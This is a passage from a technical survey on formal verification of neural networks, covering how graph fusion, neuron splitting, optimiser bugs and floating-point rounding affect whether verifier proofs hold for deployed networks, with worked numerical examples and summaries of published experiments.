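and merging them gives W₂W₁ = [2, 0], so the output is y = 2x₁. With both inputs in [−1, 1], interval propagation puts y in [−4, 4] layer by layer and in [−2, 2] after merging. It therefore proves y ≤ 3 only for the merged network.

Merging linear layers never loosens intervals in exact arithmetic. If r is the vector of half-widths of the input intervals, a layer with weights W produces half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each weight replaced by its absolute value. Two separate layers therefore give |W₂||W₁|r, and the merged layer gives |W₂W₁|r. By the triangle inequality, no entry of |W₂W₁| exceeds the corresponding entry of |W₂||W₁|. In the example, |W₂W₁| is [2, 0] and |W₂||W₁| is [2, 2].

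Folding batch normalisation, by contrast, does not change the intervals. The normalisation rescales and shifts each neuron separately, so this step loses no dependence between neurons that folding could recover. In the numerical example above, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the output interval is [−5.5, 0.5] before and after folding.

Backward linear bounds give [−2, 2] for y in both versions. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) writes out the recursion, which uses the input limits only at the end. In the example, the verifier takes [1, 1] from W₂ and then computes W₂W₁ = [2, 0], the weights of the merged layer.

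Merging can still help a verifier that uses backward bounds only for the final output and interval bounds for hidden neurons. Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(y + 3). In the unmerged network, the verifier computes a range of [−1, 7] for y + 3, so it treats the neuron as unstable and has to approximate it or split cases. In the merged network, the computed range is [1, 5], so the neuron is linear. A complete verifier with enough time will reach the same verdict on both networks.

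### Different rounding

Now suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits. One layer multiplies its input by 0.333, and a normalisation multiplies the result by 3. For the input 0.77, the unfused network computes

0.333 × 0.77 = 0.25641, which rounds to 0.256, and 3 × 0.256 = 0.768.

The fused network stores the weight 3 × 0.333 = 0.999 and computes

0.999 × 0.77 = 0.76923, which rounds to 0.769.

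Suppose the property is y ≥ 0.769 at this input. The exact value is 0.76923, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic returns unsat for both files. The fused program satisfies the property, but the unfused one violates it. A team that tested the fused file but deployed the unfused one would miss the violation.

The fused weight in that example needed no rounding. When a fused weight does need rounding, the two files no longer define the same real-valued network. If the first weight is 0.334 instead, its product with 3 is 1.002, which the fused file stores as 1.00. For the input 0.5, the unfused network returns 0.501, which is exact, and the fused one returns 0.500, so this time fusion makes the output less accurate. For the property y ≥ 0.501, a verifier can correctly answer unsat on the unfused file and sat on the fused file.

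In binary32, the stored weights typically change by only a few parts in ten million or less. A practical reason they change at all is that the tool described in *SlimONNX* converts the newly computed weights back to the number type of the old ones. Verdicts can then conflict only if the property holds by a very small margin or a later operation magnifies the difference. Batch normalisation can do the latter. For a channel with almost no variance and ε = 0.00001, it multiplies any rounding error already in z by 1/s, which is about 316.

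Measured differences are usually small. *Forge-UGC* (2026) describes a compiler that removed 17% to 22% of the graph nodes from six language models, mainly by fusing parts of the attention mechanism. The models were compared only on sample inputs, and for the five that ran in half precision, the largest change in any output score was below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Neighbouring half-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are about 10⁻³ apart, so the comparison presumably used scores in a wider format.

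A small error in one operator can still alter a decision later in the network. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports tests of replacement GPU kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. All the replacements had passed a check that their results were close enough to the originals', but 55% of 2,739 trials still changed at least one of the model's final outputs. The median trial changed 0.07% of the outputs, and 24 trials changed more than half. The study replaced kernels instead of fusing graph nodes, so its percentages don't apply to fusion, but they show that a tolerance test on one operator is weak evidence about the whole network.

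### Splitting neurons to make verification harder

ReluSplitter, a tool presented in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025), provides the clearest evidence that the form of a graph matters to verifiers. It reverses simplification by replacing one neuron with three, without changing the real-valued function.

Their example contains the neuron n = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The ReLU's input lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and the verifier can treat it as linear. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside that range, here 4.5. With t = x₁ + x₂ + 1 − 4.5, the new neurons are

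a = ReLU(t), b = ReLU(−t), n′ = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

For every t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so n′ equals n. But t ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, which makes both a and b unstable. The example network goes from two unstable neurons to four, and from 4 activation patterns to 16. Many of the 16 can never occur, because a and b are never both positive, but the verifier has to rule them out. The full method also multiplies the inputs of a and b by chosen factors and divides by the same factors afterwards.

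The split prevents linear bound propagation alone from proving that n − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.5. Over the allowed inputs, n − x₁ − x₂ is always 1, and linear bound propagation on the original network returns exactly 1, which proves the property. In the split network, it must replace a with an upper line, 0.625t + 0.9375, and b with a lower line. The best lower line for b is −0.375t, which gives an upper bound of 1.9375, so the verdict is unknown. Bounding the cases t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0 separately brings the bound back to 1.

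Interval propagation puts a in [0, 2.5] and b in [0, 1.5], so n′ lies in [3, 7], the same range as n. It cannot prove the property for either network. By contrast, merging linear layers helped interval propagation but made no difference to backward linear bounds. Whether a rewrite makes verification easier therefore depends on the verifier's method as well as on the graph.

Li and Nguyen took 350 problems from four VNN-COMP benchmarks that verifiers had solved within one or two minutes. They made two new versions of each problem: one with split neurons, and a baseline with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. The baseline replaced ReLU(z) with, for example, ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z). Both versions had three times the original time limit. The table gives the extra running time of the split version over the baseline, as a multiple of the original running time. Each cell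 gives the mean, then the median.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu (156 problems) | MNIST_FC (41) | Oval21 (86) | SRI_ResNet (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.06 / 0.02 | 11.54 / 0.02 | 1.86 / 0.79 | 3.17 / 0.00 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.72 / 0.09 | 5.28 / 0.25 | 8.72 / 1.49 | 3.87 / 0.68 |
| nnenum | 0.31 / 0.04 | 5.91 / 3.01 | not run | not run |
| Marabou | 1.59 / 0.32 | 5.82 / 0.73 | not run | not run |

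The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of problems became far harder. Most of the time spent on the easiest problems is start-up time, which splitting barely affects. On some of the harder problems, verifiers no longer reached a verdict. Of the 41 split MNIST_FC problems, Marabou ran out of time on 13, α,β-CROWN on 3, nnenum on 1 and NeuralSAT on none. On the two image benchmarks, Li and Nguyen reran 55 timed-out problems with a new limit of 20 minutes, and only 7 were solved.

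Network size alone did not reliably predict how hard verification was. Marabou solved the baseline versions of MNIST_FC about a fifth faster than the smaller originals. α,β-CROWN timed out on some SRI_ResNet baselines but solved both their original and split versions. nnenum sometimes crashed on split networks that the other verifiers handled, probably because of a bug.

No verifier returned sat for one version of a problem and unsat for another, so all the observed changes were lost verdicts. This is reassuring, though the experiment was not designed to find properties near a rounding boundary. Li and Nguyen's proof that splitting is exact holds over the reals. On the three-digit machine, an offset of 500 would change a neuron's value from 1.23 to 1, because 1.23 − 500 rounds to −499 and 500 − 499 = 1. Li and Nguyen choose the scaling factors from a range meant to avoid excessive floating-point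 error.

The split networks in VNN-COMP 2026, which Ladner and colleagues list as relusplitter_2026, are useful to the organisers because each has the same correct answer as its original, at least in real arithmetic. Organisers who know the answer for one network therefore also know it for the other.

### Simplifiers made for verification

DNNV and SlimONNX instead rewrite graphs to make them easier for verifiers to handle. DNNV, the older of the two, mainly addresses whether a verifier can read a network at all. *DNNV* reports a test with 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks. Of the 223 pairings that were possible in principle, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. The verifier nnenum went from one usable benchmark to 13. Graph simplification accounts for only part of this improvement, since DNNV also translates file formats and rewrites properties. For many pairings, though, the only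 available verdict was on a rewritten network.

*SlimONNX* observes that most ONNX tools optimise for running speed. A runtime such as NVIDIA's TensorRT can combine a convolution, a normalisation, a ReLU and a pooling step into a single GPU program, which is fast but hides the intermediate values that a verifier needs to bound. SlimONNX fuses more conservatively and keeps the layers visible. It also sorts the nodes and weights into a fixed order, after an early version produced different graphs from the same file on different runs.

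The tool processed all 23 benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2024, more than 100 networks, without a crash. Its test compares the original and simplified networks on ten random inputs, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and a small absolute tolerance. This would catch most wrong formulas, but not an error confined to a small part of the input space. The relative tolerance is also about 170 times the rounding error of a single binary32 operation. *SlimONNX* also claims that smaller graphs give tighter bounds and faster verification, but reports no verification times. Under interval propagation, the algebra above supports the claim of tighter bounds for merged linear layers but not for folded batch normalisation.

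Neither account compares a verifier's verdicts on the same network before and after fusion. Li and Nguyen's experiment comes closest, but it measures the effect of adding neurons. It would be easy to test the effect of fusion directly by giving each verifier both files with the same property and time limit, and recording changed verdicts separately from changed running times.

### Faults in graph optimisers

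The rewrites described so far all implement their formulas correctly, but optimisers also contain bugs. *DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool from the ONNX project with 47 rewriting passes. Other tools build on it, including ONNX Simplifier, which many people use to clean up exported files.

They used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. They applied the optimiser's default passes, all fusions or eliminations, to 130 networks from ONNX's public collection. They then ran each original and its optimised version in ONNX Runtime, using 5,500 photographs for the image networks. Whenever the outputs differed, they applied the passes one at a time to find the cause.

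In 12 of the 130 cases, the optimiser crashed or wrote an invalid network. Outputs changed in 34 cases: 28 of the 93 image classifiers, 5 of the 30 networks that locate or outline objects, and 1 of the 7 text models. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them new.

One of the faulty passes folds batch normalisation into a convolution. In EfficientNet-Lite4, an image classifier, it should have produced one convolution with new weights, but it left several nodes that computed the normalisation formula step by step. In another network, the same pass stored a weight twice, and the resulting model failed to run.

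Louloudakis and Rajan list 13 models with changed labels. They attribute 2 to this fusion pass and the other 11 to a silent upgrade of the file from version 3 of the ONNX format to version 4, but do not explain how the upgrade altered the results. It may have changed which fusions the runtime itself applies. Since version 4, a weight that the file also lists as an input is only a default value, which the caller may replace. ONNX Runtime then can't treat the weight as a constant and may skip fusions that it would otherwise apply.

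It is also unclear how many of the changes are real faults. Louloudakis and Rajan expected no differences, because the passes do not alter numerical precision. But folding can change the rounding at the same precision, and a tiny change can swap two classes with nearly equal scores. The test counted a change anywhere in a classifier's ten highest-ranked labels, but the top label never changed. For six of the 13 models the largest difference was 0.02%, or about one photograph in 5,500. Rounding could easily explain that, but it is a less convincing explanation for one version of ResNet-50, where the ten highest labels differed for 13% of the photographs.

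A fusion error is easier to detect when it makes a true property false than when it makes a false property true. In the first case, the verifier finds a counterexample, and running it on the original network exposes the error. *DNNV* makes this kind of check by running the network on every counterexample before reporting it. In the second case, the verdict is unsat, so there is no counterexample to run, and only a comparison of the two networks could reveal the error.

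Runtime optimisers also have bugs, which affect the deployed network after verification has finished. *NNSmith* (2022) reports 72 new bugs in an exporter and three runtimes or compilers. Of these, 43 were in graph transformation, including 10 in ONNX Runtime. Most of the 43 caused crashes, but 9 produced wrong results. A user can tell ONNX Runtime to save its optimised graph, and then verify that file. This works only with the milder optimisation settings, because the stronger ones insert operators outside the ONNX standard.

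Random testing finds such bugs slowly, since a random graph seldom contains the pattern that triggers a particular optimisation. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports that an earlier tool that aimed its tests at specific optimisations triggered them in only 22% of attempts on ONNX Runtime. The paper's method extracts patterns from the compilers' own tests and builds them into larger graphs. On average, its tests covered 51% more branches of the optimisation code than tests built from patterns unrelated to optimisation.

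George and colleagues prove that a fused version of attention equals its standard definition for every input. This rules out a wrong formula but not errors in the GPU code that executes the fused operator, because the proof covers only the operator's mathematical description.

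## Rounding in the deployed network

Even if the export was faithful, every fusion was correct, and a verifier has proved the property over the reals, the deployed program still rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. The proof carries over to that program only if it established the property with a margin larger than the error rounding can cause.

### A bound for one neuron

Before its activation function, a neuron computes a sum of n products, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. In the rounding model from earlier, each operation multiplies its exact result by some factor 1 + δ. Write u for the limit on |δ|, which is 2⁻²⁴ in binary32. For three products added from left to right, the computed sum is

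((w₁x₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂x₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₄) + w₃x₃(1 + δ₃))(1 + δ₅).

The first product passes through three roundings, one in its own multiplication and two in additions. Among n products, none passes through more than n roundings. As long as nu is below 1, n such factors multiplied together differ from 1 by at most γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), which gives the standard bound

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ Σ|wᵢxᵢ|.

For n = 1000 in binary32, γₙ is about 0.00006. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the computed sum is off by at most about 0.006.

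The bound depends on the size of the products, which can be much larger than their sum. If positive and negative products cancel to leave 0.5, an error of 0.006 is more than 1% of the result. The extra neuron described earlier, which adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, is an extreme case. The absolute values of its terms total about 33.5 million, so the bound is about 6, although the exact sum is 1. The property held over the reals with a margin of only 0.25, so anyone who had calculated the bound would have seen that the proof might not carry over.

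As Murray points out, the bound holds for every order of addition, because no order can put a product through more than n − 1 additions. Some orders give a much smaller bound. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) represents an order as a tree, whose height is the largest number of additions any term goes through. Adding from left to right gives a height of n − 1, while adding the products in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, gives about log₂ n. With 1000 products, each then goes through at most 10 additions and one multiplication, and the bound falls from 0.006 to 0.00007. The actual error is usually smaller still because rounding errors partly cancel. If they behaved like independent random numbers, their total would grow roughly with √n, but a proof that covers every input can't assume this.

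The error bound is much larger at lower precision. In binary16, or half precision, u is 2⁻¹¹, and the same 1000 products give an error bound of about 95 on a sum that cannot exceed 100. The formula gives no bound when n is 2048 or more. Many accelerators multiply binary16 numbers but add the products in binary32, which avoids most of this loss of accuracy.

### Growth through the layers

A later layer receives inputs that already contain errors, stretches those errors along with the signal, and adds its own. Murray bounds the total with a recursion. Let Dₗ be a limit on the Euclidean distance between the deployed and the real-valued activations after layer l, and rₗ a limit on the length of the real-valued activation vector. Write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm of the layer's weights, the most by which W can lengthen a vector, and |W| for the matrix of absolute values. For a ReLU layer without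 biases, leaving out a tiny term for results near zero,

Dₗ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) Dₗ₋₁ + κ‖|W|‖ rₗ₋₁,

where κ is about (n + 1)u. The first term carries the old error forward and the second adds the new error. ReLU itself rounds nothing and never moves two vectors further apart.

For three layers with 1000 inputs each, ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 20, and network inputs of length at most 10, κ is about 0.00006. The first layer adds an error of up to 0.00006 × 20 × 10 = 0.012. The second can double that error and, because the signal may also have doubled, add up to 0.024 more, for a total of 0.048. The third can bring the total to 0.144. The difference between two output scores can be off by at most √2 times that, or about 0.20.

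A proof that the correct class always leads by at least 0.5 would therefore still guarantee correct classification after rounding in this network. A proof of a 0.05 lead would not be enough, although the property could still hold for the deployed network because 0.20 is a worst case. The verdict alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because most verifiers stop as soon as the lower bound on the margin reaches zero. Users can instead verify that the lead is at least 0.21, assuming that the verifier's own arithmetic is sound.

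### How much platforms differ

The general bound is pessimistic partly because it allows for every order of addition. A verifier could use a tighter bound if it were given the deployed order, but that order is often hard to find out. Most matrix libraries follow the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) interface. According to *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025), the BLAS specification leaves the order of the steps open and accepts any algorithm whose results are close enough to the textbook method's.

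Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme made the broadest measurements of the consequences in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023). They ran the same trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations with one version of TensorFlow, and obtained up to 26 different output vectors for a single network and a single input.

Of the 75 platforms, 64 computed on CPUs. Together, these gave between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the network, although each CPU always repeated its own result. The outputs differed mainly because of the width of the processors' vector instructions, which is how many numbers they handle at once and so determines how the additions are grouped. With more cores, each core had less work, eventually too little to fill the widest instructions, and some processors that had given different outputs began to give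 the same one.

Schlögl and colleagues found that outputs differed between all 11 GPU platforms, and that 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable even on the same GPU. Before the first inference, the software timed several convolution algorithms and kept the fastest. It timed each one only once, so a briefly busy connection could change which algorithm it chose. One network produced four different outputs in 33 runs on a single NVIDIA P100.

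The bound with γₙ covers every order of adding the original n products, but it does not cover every convolution algorithm. Winograd convolution, one of the candidates, saves multiplications by first transforming the image and the filter. It therefore adds up different products from the ones in the formula and needs its own error analysis.

On ordinary images the differences were tiny and rarely changed a label. Schlögl and colleagues show one image that two Intel processors and an AMD processor all labelled "shirt", with a confidence of 0.98742348 on the Intel processors and 0.98742346 on the AMD. After a deliberate search, they found an image that the Intel processors labelled "shirt" and the AMD processor labelled "coat", with confidences within about 0.0000002 of 0.5.

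Möller and colleagues extended the search to six current libraries, including Intel's, NVIDIA's and Apple's. They used three normally trained classifiers, including a public ImageNet model, and found ordinary 8-bit images whose label depended on the library. For some images, three libraries produced three different labels. The search required full access to the network, and the images it found lie almost exactly on the boundary between classes. A verifier would seldom prove robustness around such an image, because a slight change to the image would alter its label even in exact arithmetic.

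The order of addition can also depend on which other inputs arrive at the same time. Servers usually process inputs in batches, and the library chooses how to split each sum based on the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, on three GPUs and six matrix shapes. It compared the first row of the result at twelve batch sizes with the result for a batch of one. For every shape and GPU, the bits differed at eleven of the twelve sizes; the twelfth was presumably the batch of one itself. The paper's replacement keeps the order fixed, and its results matched for all 18 combinations of GPU and shape, while multiplication took a few percent longer. *DiFR* (2025) says that such methods remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but that companies often serve one model from several kinds of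 GPU with different software.

When rounding changes one word of a language model's answer, it can change the rest of the answer too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. For one model with 8 billion parameters, changing settings such as batch size and GPU type produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 8.39 percentage points. Smaller networks use the same underlying arithmetic, although these models are far too large for current verifiers and a small problem set exaggerates such swings.

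### Known and unknown order

Szász and colleagues base a precise objection to existing proofs on this variation. A practically sound verifier must cover every output in r(x; θ, E), the set of results that environment E can produce for input x. Whether interval bounds cover this set depends on how much information the verifier has about E.

Suppose first that E fixes the number format and the order of operations, and that the verifier performs the same operations on intervals, in the same format and order. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. When the network adds two computed numbers, a and b, that lie in the intervals [a⁻, a⁺] and [b⁻, b⁺], the exact sum a + b is at least a⁻ + b⁻. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and rounding to nearest never gives less than rounding down, so the network's rounded sum is at least the verifier's lower limit. By the same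 reasoning, it is at most the upper limit. A similar argument works for multiplication and ReLU, and repeating it for each operation shows that the verifier's output intervals contain the deployed network's output.

Precision and the order of operations both matter. Binary64 intervals for (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ contain only the number 1, but a binary32 program returns 0. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives an example of the effect of order, using three numbers in binary64.

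| Order | Computed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

Each interval contains the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, so all three are theoretically sound. But a verifier that adds the two 1s first gets a single-point interval, which doesn't contain the result of a program that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds each 1. Outward rounding doesn't widen this interval because it covers only the verifier's own rounding errors, and the verifier makes none when it adds in this order.

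Linear bound propagation has this problem even with a known order of operations. It combines the weights of neighbouring layers as it substitutes backwards, so its calculation differs from the network's. For example, it simplifies (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ to x before any rounding occurs, while the binary32 program returns 0 for every x between 0 and 1.

Szász and colleagues report that every verifier they tested wrongly certified networks built to exploit arithmetic differences between the verifier and the deployed program.

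Computing an interval for every possible order and taking the union is infeasible for any real layer, since even ten numbers have 34,459,425 different orders, counting a + b and b + a as the same. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* proves a related result that supports their argument. For a mixture of positive and negative numbers, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard. However, a verifier only needs limits that are certainly wide enough, not the best order or the exact range of results, and the bound with γₙ provides such limits with a single sum. It remains an open question whether they are tight enough to prove anything useful.

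GPUPoly, an earlier tool described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), tried to cover every order of summation. It replaces each coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval, rounds outwards, and moves every term of a sum to the next representable number in the unfavourable direction. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. One step per term may not be enough, though. In binary64, adding ten ones to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³, but adding the ones together first gives 2⁵³ + 10. Moving each of the eleven terms by one step lowers the second total by only a few units, so bounds computed in that order still exclude 2⁵³.

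The Szeged group has since developed verifiers. In slides from February 2026, Szász presents FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which account for the order of addition, and states that only these two can bound the errors the earlier networks exploited. The slides give no running times or success rates on ordinary networks, and the group was still preparing the work for publication.

### Certification with an allowance for rounding

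Murray's work, published in 2026, comes closest to answering whether safe limits can be useful. It concerns Lipschitz-based certification, a quick way of proving local robustness. For an input x and each rival class j, let mⱼ(x) be the margin, the amount by which the winning score exceeds that of j. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant Lⱼ, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Lⱼd. If

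mⱼ(x) > Lⱼε

for every rival class, then no input within ε of x has a different label. The certifier derives the constants from the spectral norms of the weight matrices, once per network, and each check then takes milliseconds.

Lⱼ usually overstates how fast the margin can fall, so most certificates have some slack. Murray tested whether this slack is enough to absorb rounding in the network, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Any false certificate would therefore be due to the network's rounding alone.

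Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers and stopped the search after 30 per network. In each case the certifier declared an input robust, but the binary32 program gave a nearby input a different label. The radii of these certificates ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. For the same networks run in binary16, they ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009. A second search found no false certificates. It used real test images, 8-bit pixels and the usual evaluation radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

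Murray then altered the weights to increase rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude while hardly changing the real-valued margins. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another 8-bit image within the radius that the binary32 program labelled differently. The same experiment refuted 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The search may have missed other false certificates.

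No larger Lipschitz constant would solve this. Two inputs can be as close as the format allows and still fall on different sides of a rounding step, which moves the output by a fixed amount, so the change is not proportional to the distance. Murray keeps the constant for the real-valued network and subtracts the rounding separately. The corrected condition is

m̂ⱼ(x) − Lⱼε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

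Here m̂ⱼ(x) is the margin the deployed program produces at x. E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. Subtracting E_centre from m̂ⱼ(x) gives a lower bound on the real-valued margin at x. Subtracting Lⱼε extends that bound to the real-valued margin at any input within ε of x, and subtracting E_ball turns it into a bound on the deployed margin there. With a margin of 1, Lⱼ = 2 and ε = 0.3, the old condition holds by 0.4. The new one holds if each rounding term is 0.1 and fails if each is 0.25.

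Both rounding terms come from the layer-by-layer recursion. The recursion is valid only if no number overflows, so the certifier also checks for overflow over the whole region around x. Murray offers a less pessimistic version for use before deployment. It runs the network in binary64, measures how far the binary32 activations at x differ from the binary64 ones, and adds the small error bound of the binary64 run. It also replaces worst-case bounds on activation size with bounds based on the measured sizes.

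The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified under each condition, for networks running in binary32. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
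| HIGGS, 1024 neurons wide | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii. The loss is modest for five of the six networks in the table. CIFAR-10 loses 27 percentage points because its inputs are long vectors and its radius is small. Rounding errors grow with the input's length, while the room that the proof needs for perturbations grows with the radius. The ratio of input length to radius is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST ByClass, which uses the same architecture and loses only about 1 point, so the size of the network does not explain the difference. Width also has some effect. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 neurons per layer to 1024, the loss rose from 0.42 to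 5.93 points, and measurements recovered about four-fifths of it.

In binary64 the allowance cost nothing. In binary16 it cost everything, and the certifier could not certify a single input.

The checks took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Murray also compared the results with GPUPoly, counting images that were both certified and correctly labelled. In its binary32 mode, GPUPoly reached 90.46% on MNIST but no more than 0.02% on the other four image networks. Murray's certifier, with measurements, reached between 27.52% and 95.31% on the five. GPUPoly's bounds are not generally weaker. When both methods ignored rounding, GPUPoly reached 41.26% on CIFAR-10 against 35.95% for Murray's, though it was proving robustness over a somewhat smaller region. But GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the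 layers. Even a version modified to allow too little for rounding fell to 3.00%.

The theory covers fully connected layers with activations that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU. It doesn't yet cover sigmoid, residual connections, fused operators or special-purpose hardware. Murray expects ordinary convolutions to fit the theory, though a runtime that switched to Winograd convolution would violate its assumptions. The proofs are machine-checked, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not.

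### Ordinary networks and small margins

In normally trained binary32 networks, unlike contrived ones, rounding matters mostly for proofs with almost no margin. Murray's figures are the best evidence for this. A search among real test images found no false certificates, but this is weak evidence because the search could have missed some. The corrected condition provides stronger evidence because it proves that a certificate survives rounding. With measurements, it confirms the equivalent of at least 98% of the original certificates on five of the six networks and 71% on CIFAR-10. The remaining certificates may well be true, since the limits are pessimistic. Manino and colleagues write that rounding discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce, but "many" looks too strong for robustness proofs of normally trained binary32 networks.

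Some properties have no margin, even in natural networks. Monotonicity is one, because the outputs for two neighbouring inputs can be arbitrarily close. In the earlier SoftSign example, the two inputs are three binary32 steps apart, and the exact value of the function rises by about 10⁻⁸ between them. Binary32 numbers near the result are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the format could not represent this rise even with perfect rounding, and the rounded denominator turns it into a drop of one step. Such a drop would be harmless in most systems, but a larger proof that relied on monotonicity would have a false premise.

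Complete verifiers also certify properties with smaller margins than Lipschitz-based ones do, because they aim to prove every true property, including those that are only just true. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs around which a complete verifier wrongly certified a pretrained network as robust. The inputs were contrived, since the method looks for ones that lie almost exactly ε from a change of label, but the network was not. The result therefore counts against the first half of the objection and supports the second.

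The objection is weaker for low-precision formats. Murray's binary16 counterexamples had radii up to 0.009, which is only about a sixteenth of CIFAR-10's standard radius of 0.141 but thousands of times larger than the radii found in binary32. Nobody has yet shown that useful proofs still hold under the rounding in binary16 networks of this size. Accumulating the products in binary32 would probably help a great deal, but Murray's theory doesn't yet model it.

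The objection also depends on the user knowing where the network came from. Someone who verifies a network that they downloaded or got from a supplier can't assume it was trained normally, and neither test accuracy nor a verdict over the reals would have exposed Murray's altered networks. An explicit rounding bound does expose them, and it needs at most a few minutes of preparation for networks like those Murray tested.

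## Rounding inside the verifier

The rounding allowances in the previous section work only if the verifier calculates its own bounds correctly. Verifiers also compute in floating point, so they can be wrong about the real-valued network even before it runs on a device. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reported that numerical error had led two verifiers to certify false properties. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that round-off can also make a complete verifier certify a false property.

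### One sum, rounded two ways

Suppose a neuron computes y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and each of the other inputs lies between 0 and 0.004. The largest possible y is 1.012, which interval propagation computes by adding the four upper limits. Between 1 and 10, a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits can store only multiples of 0.01, so it must round after each addition.

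| Upper limit after adding | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ to x₁ | 1.004 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| x₃ | 1.008 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| x₄ | 1.012 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

When the verifier rounds to nearest, each small term is lost as it is added, so the verifier computes an upper limit of 1.00 for y and reports a proof of y ≤ 1.01, which is false. Rounding up after every addition gives a valid but loose limit of 1.03. The verifier then correctly returns "unknown" for y ≤ 1.01, but it also returns "unknown" for y ≤ 1.02, which is true. Adding the three small limits first gives exactly 0.012, and 1.012 then rounds up to 1.02, which is enough to prove y ≤ 1.02. Rounding to nearest in this order gives 1.01, so the verifier still reports the false proof.

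The outward rounding used in the last column must also apply to the numbers in the property. The binary32 number nearest to 0.7 is about 0.69999999, so a verifier that rounds an upper input limit of 0.7 to nearest leaves the inputs between those two values unchecked.

Linear bounds are harder to round safely than intervals. Rounding a coefficient c down lowers the product cx if x is positive but raises it if x is negative, so neither direction is always safe. A verifier can store each coefficient as an interval, as GPUPoly does, or calculate the largest error the rounding could cause and add it to the constant term.

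Branch and bound makes small errors more dangerous. A hard property may need very many branches, and an unsat verdict is correct only if the verifier was right to drop every one. It drops a branch as soon as the lower bound reaches zero, so many of the final bounds are barely above zero.

Such errors have had consequences outside contrived sums. Murray cites work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein on certifiers that calculate how far an input can move without changing its label. Rounding in the certifiers' own arithmetic made these distances too large, and the researchers found adversarial examples within them.

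### Rounding on graphics processors

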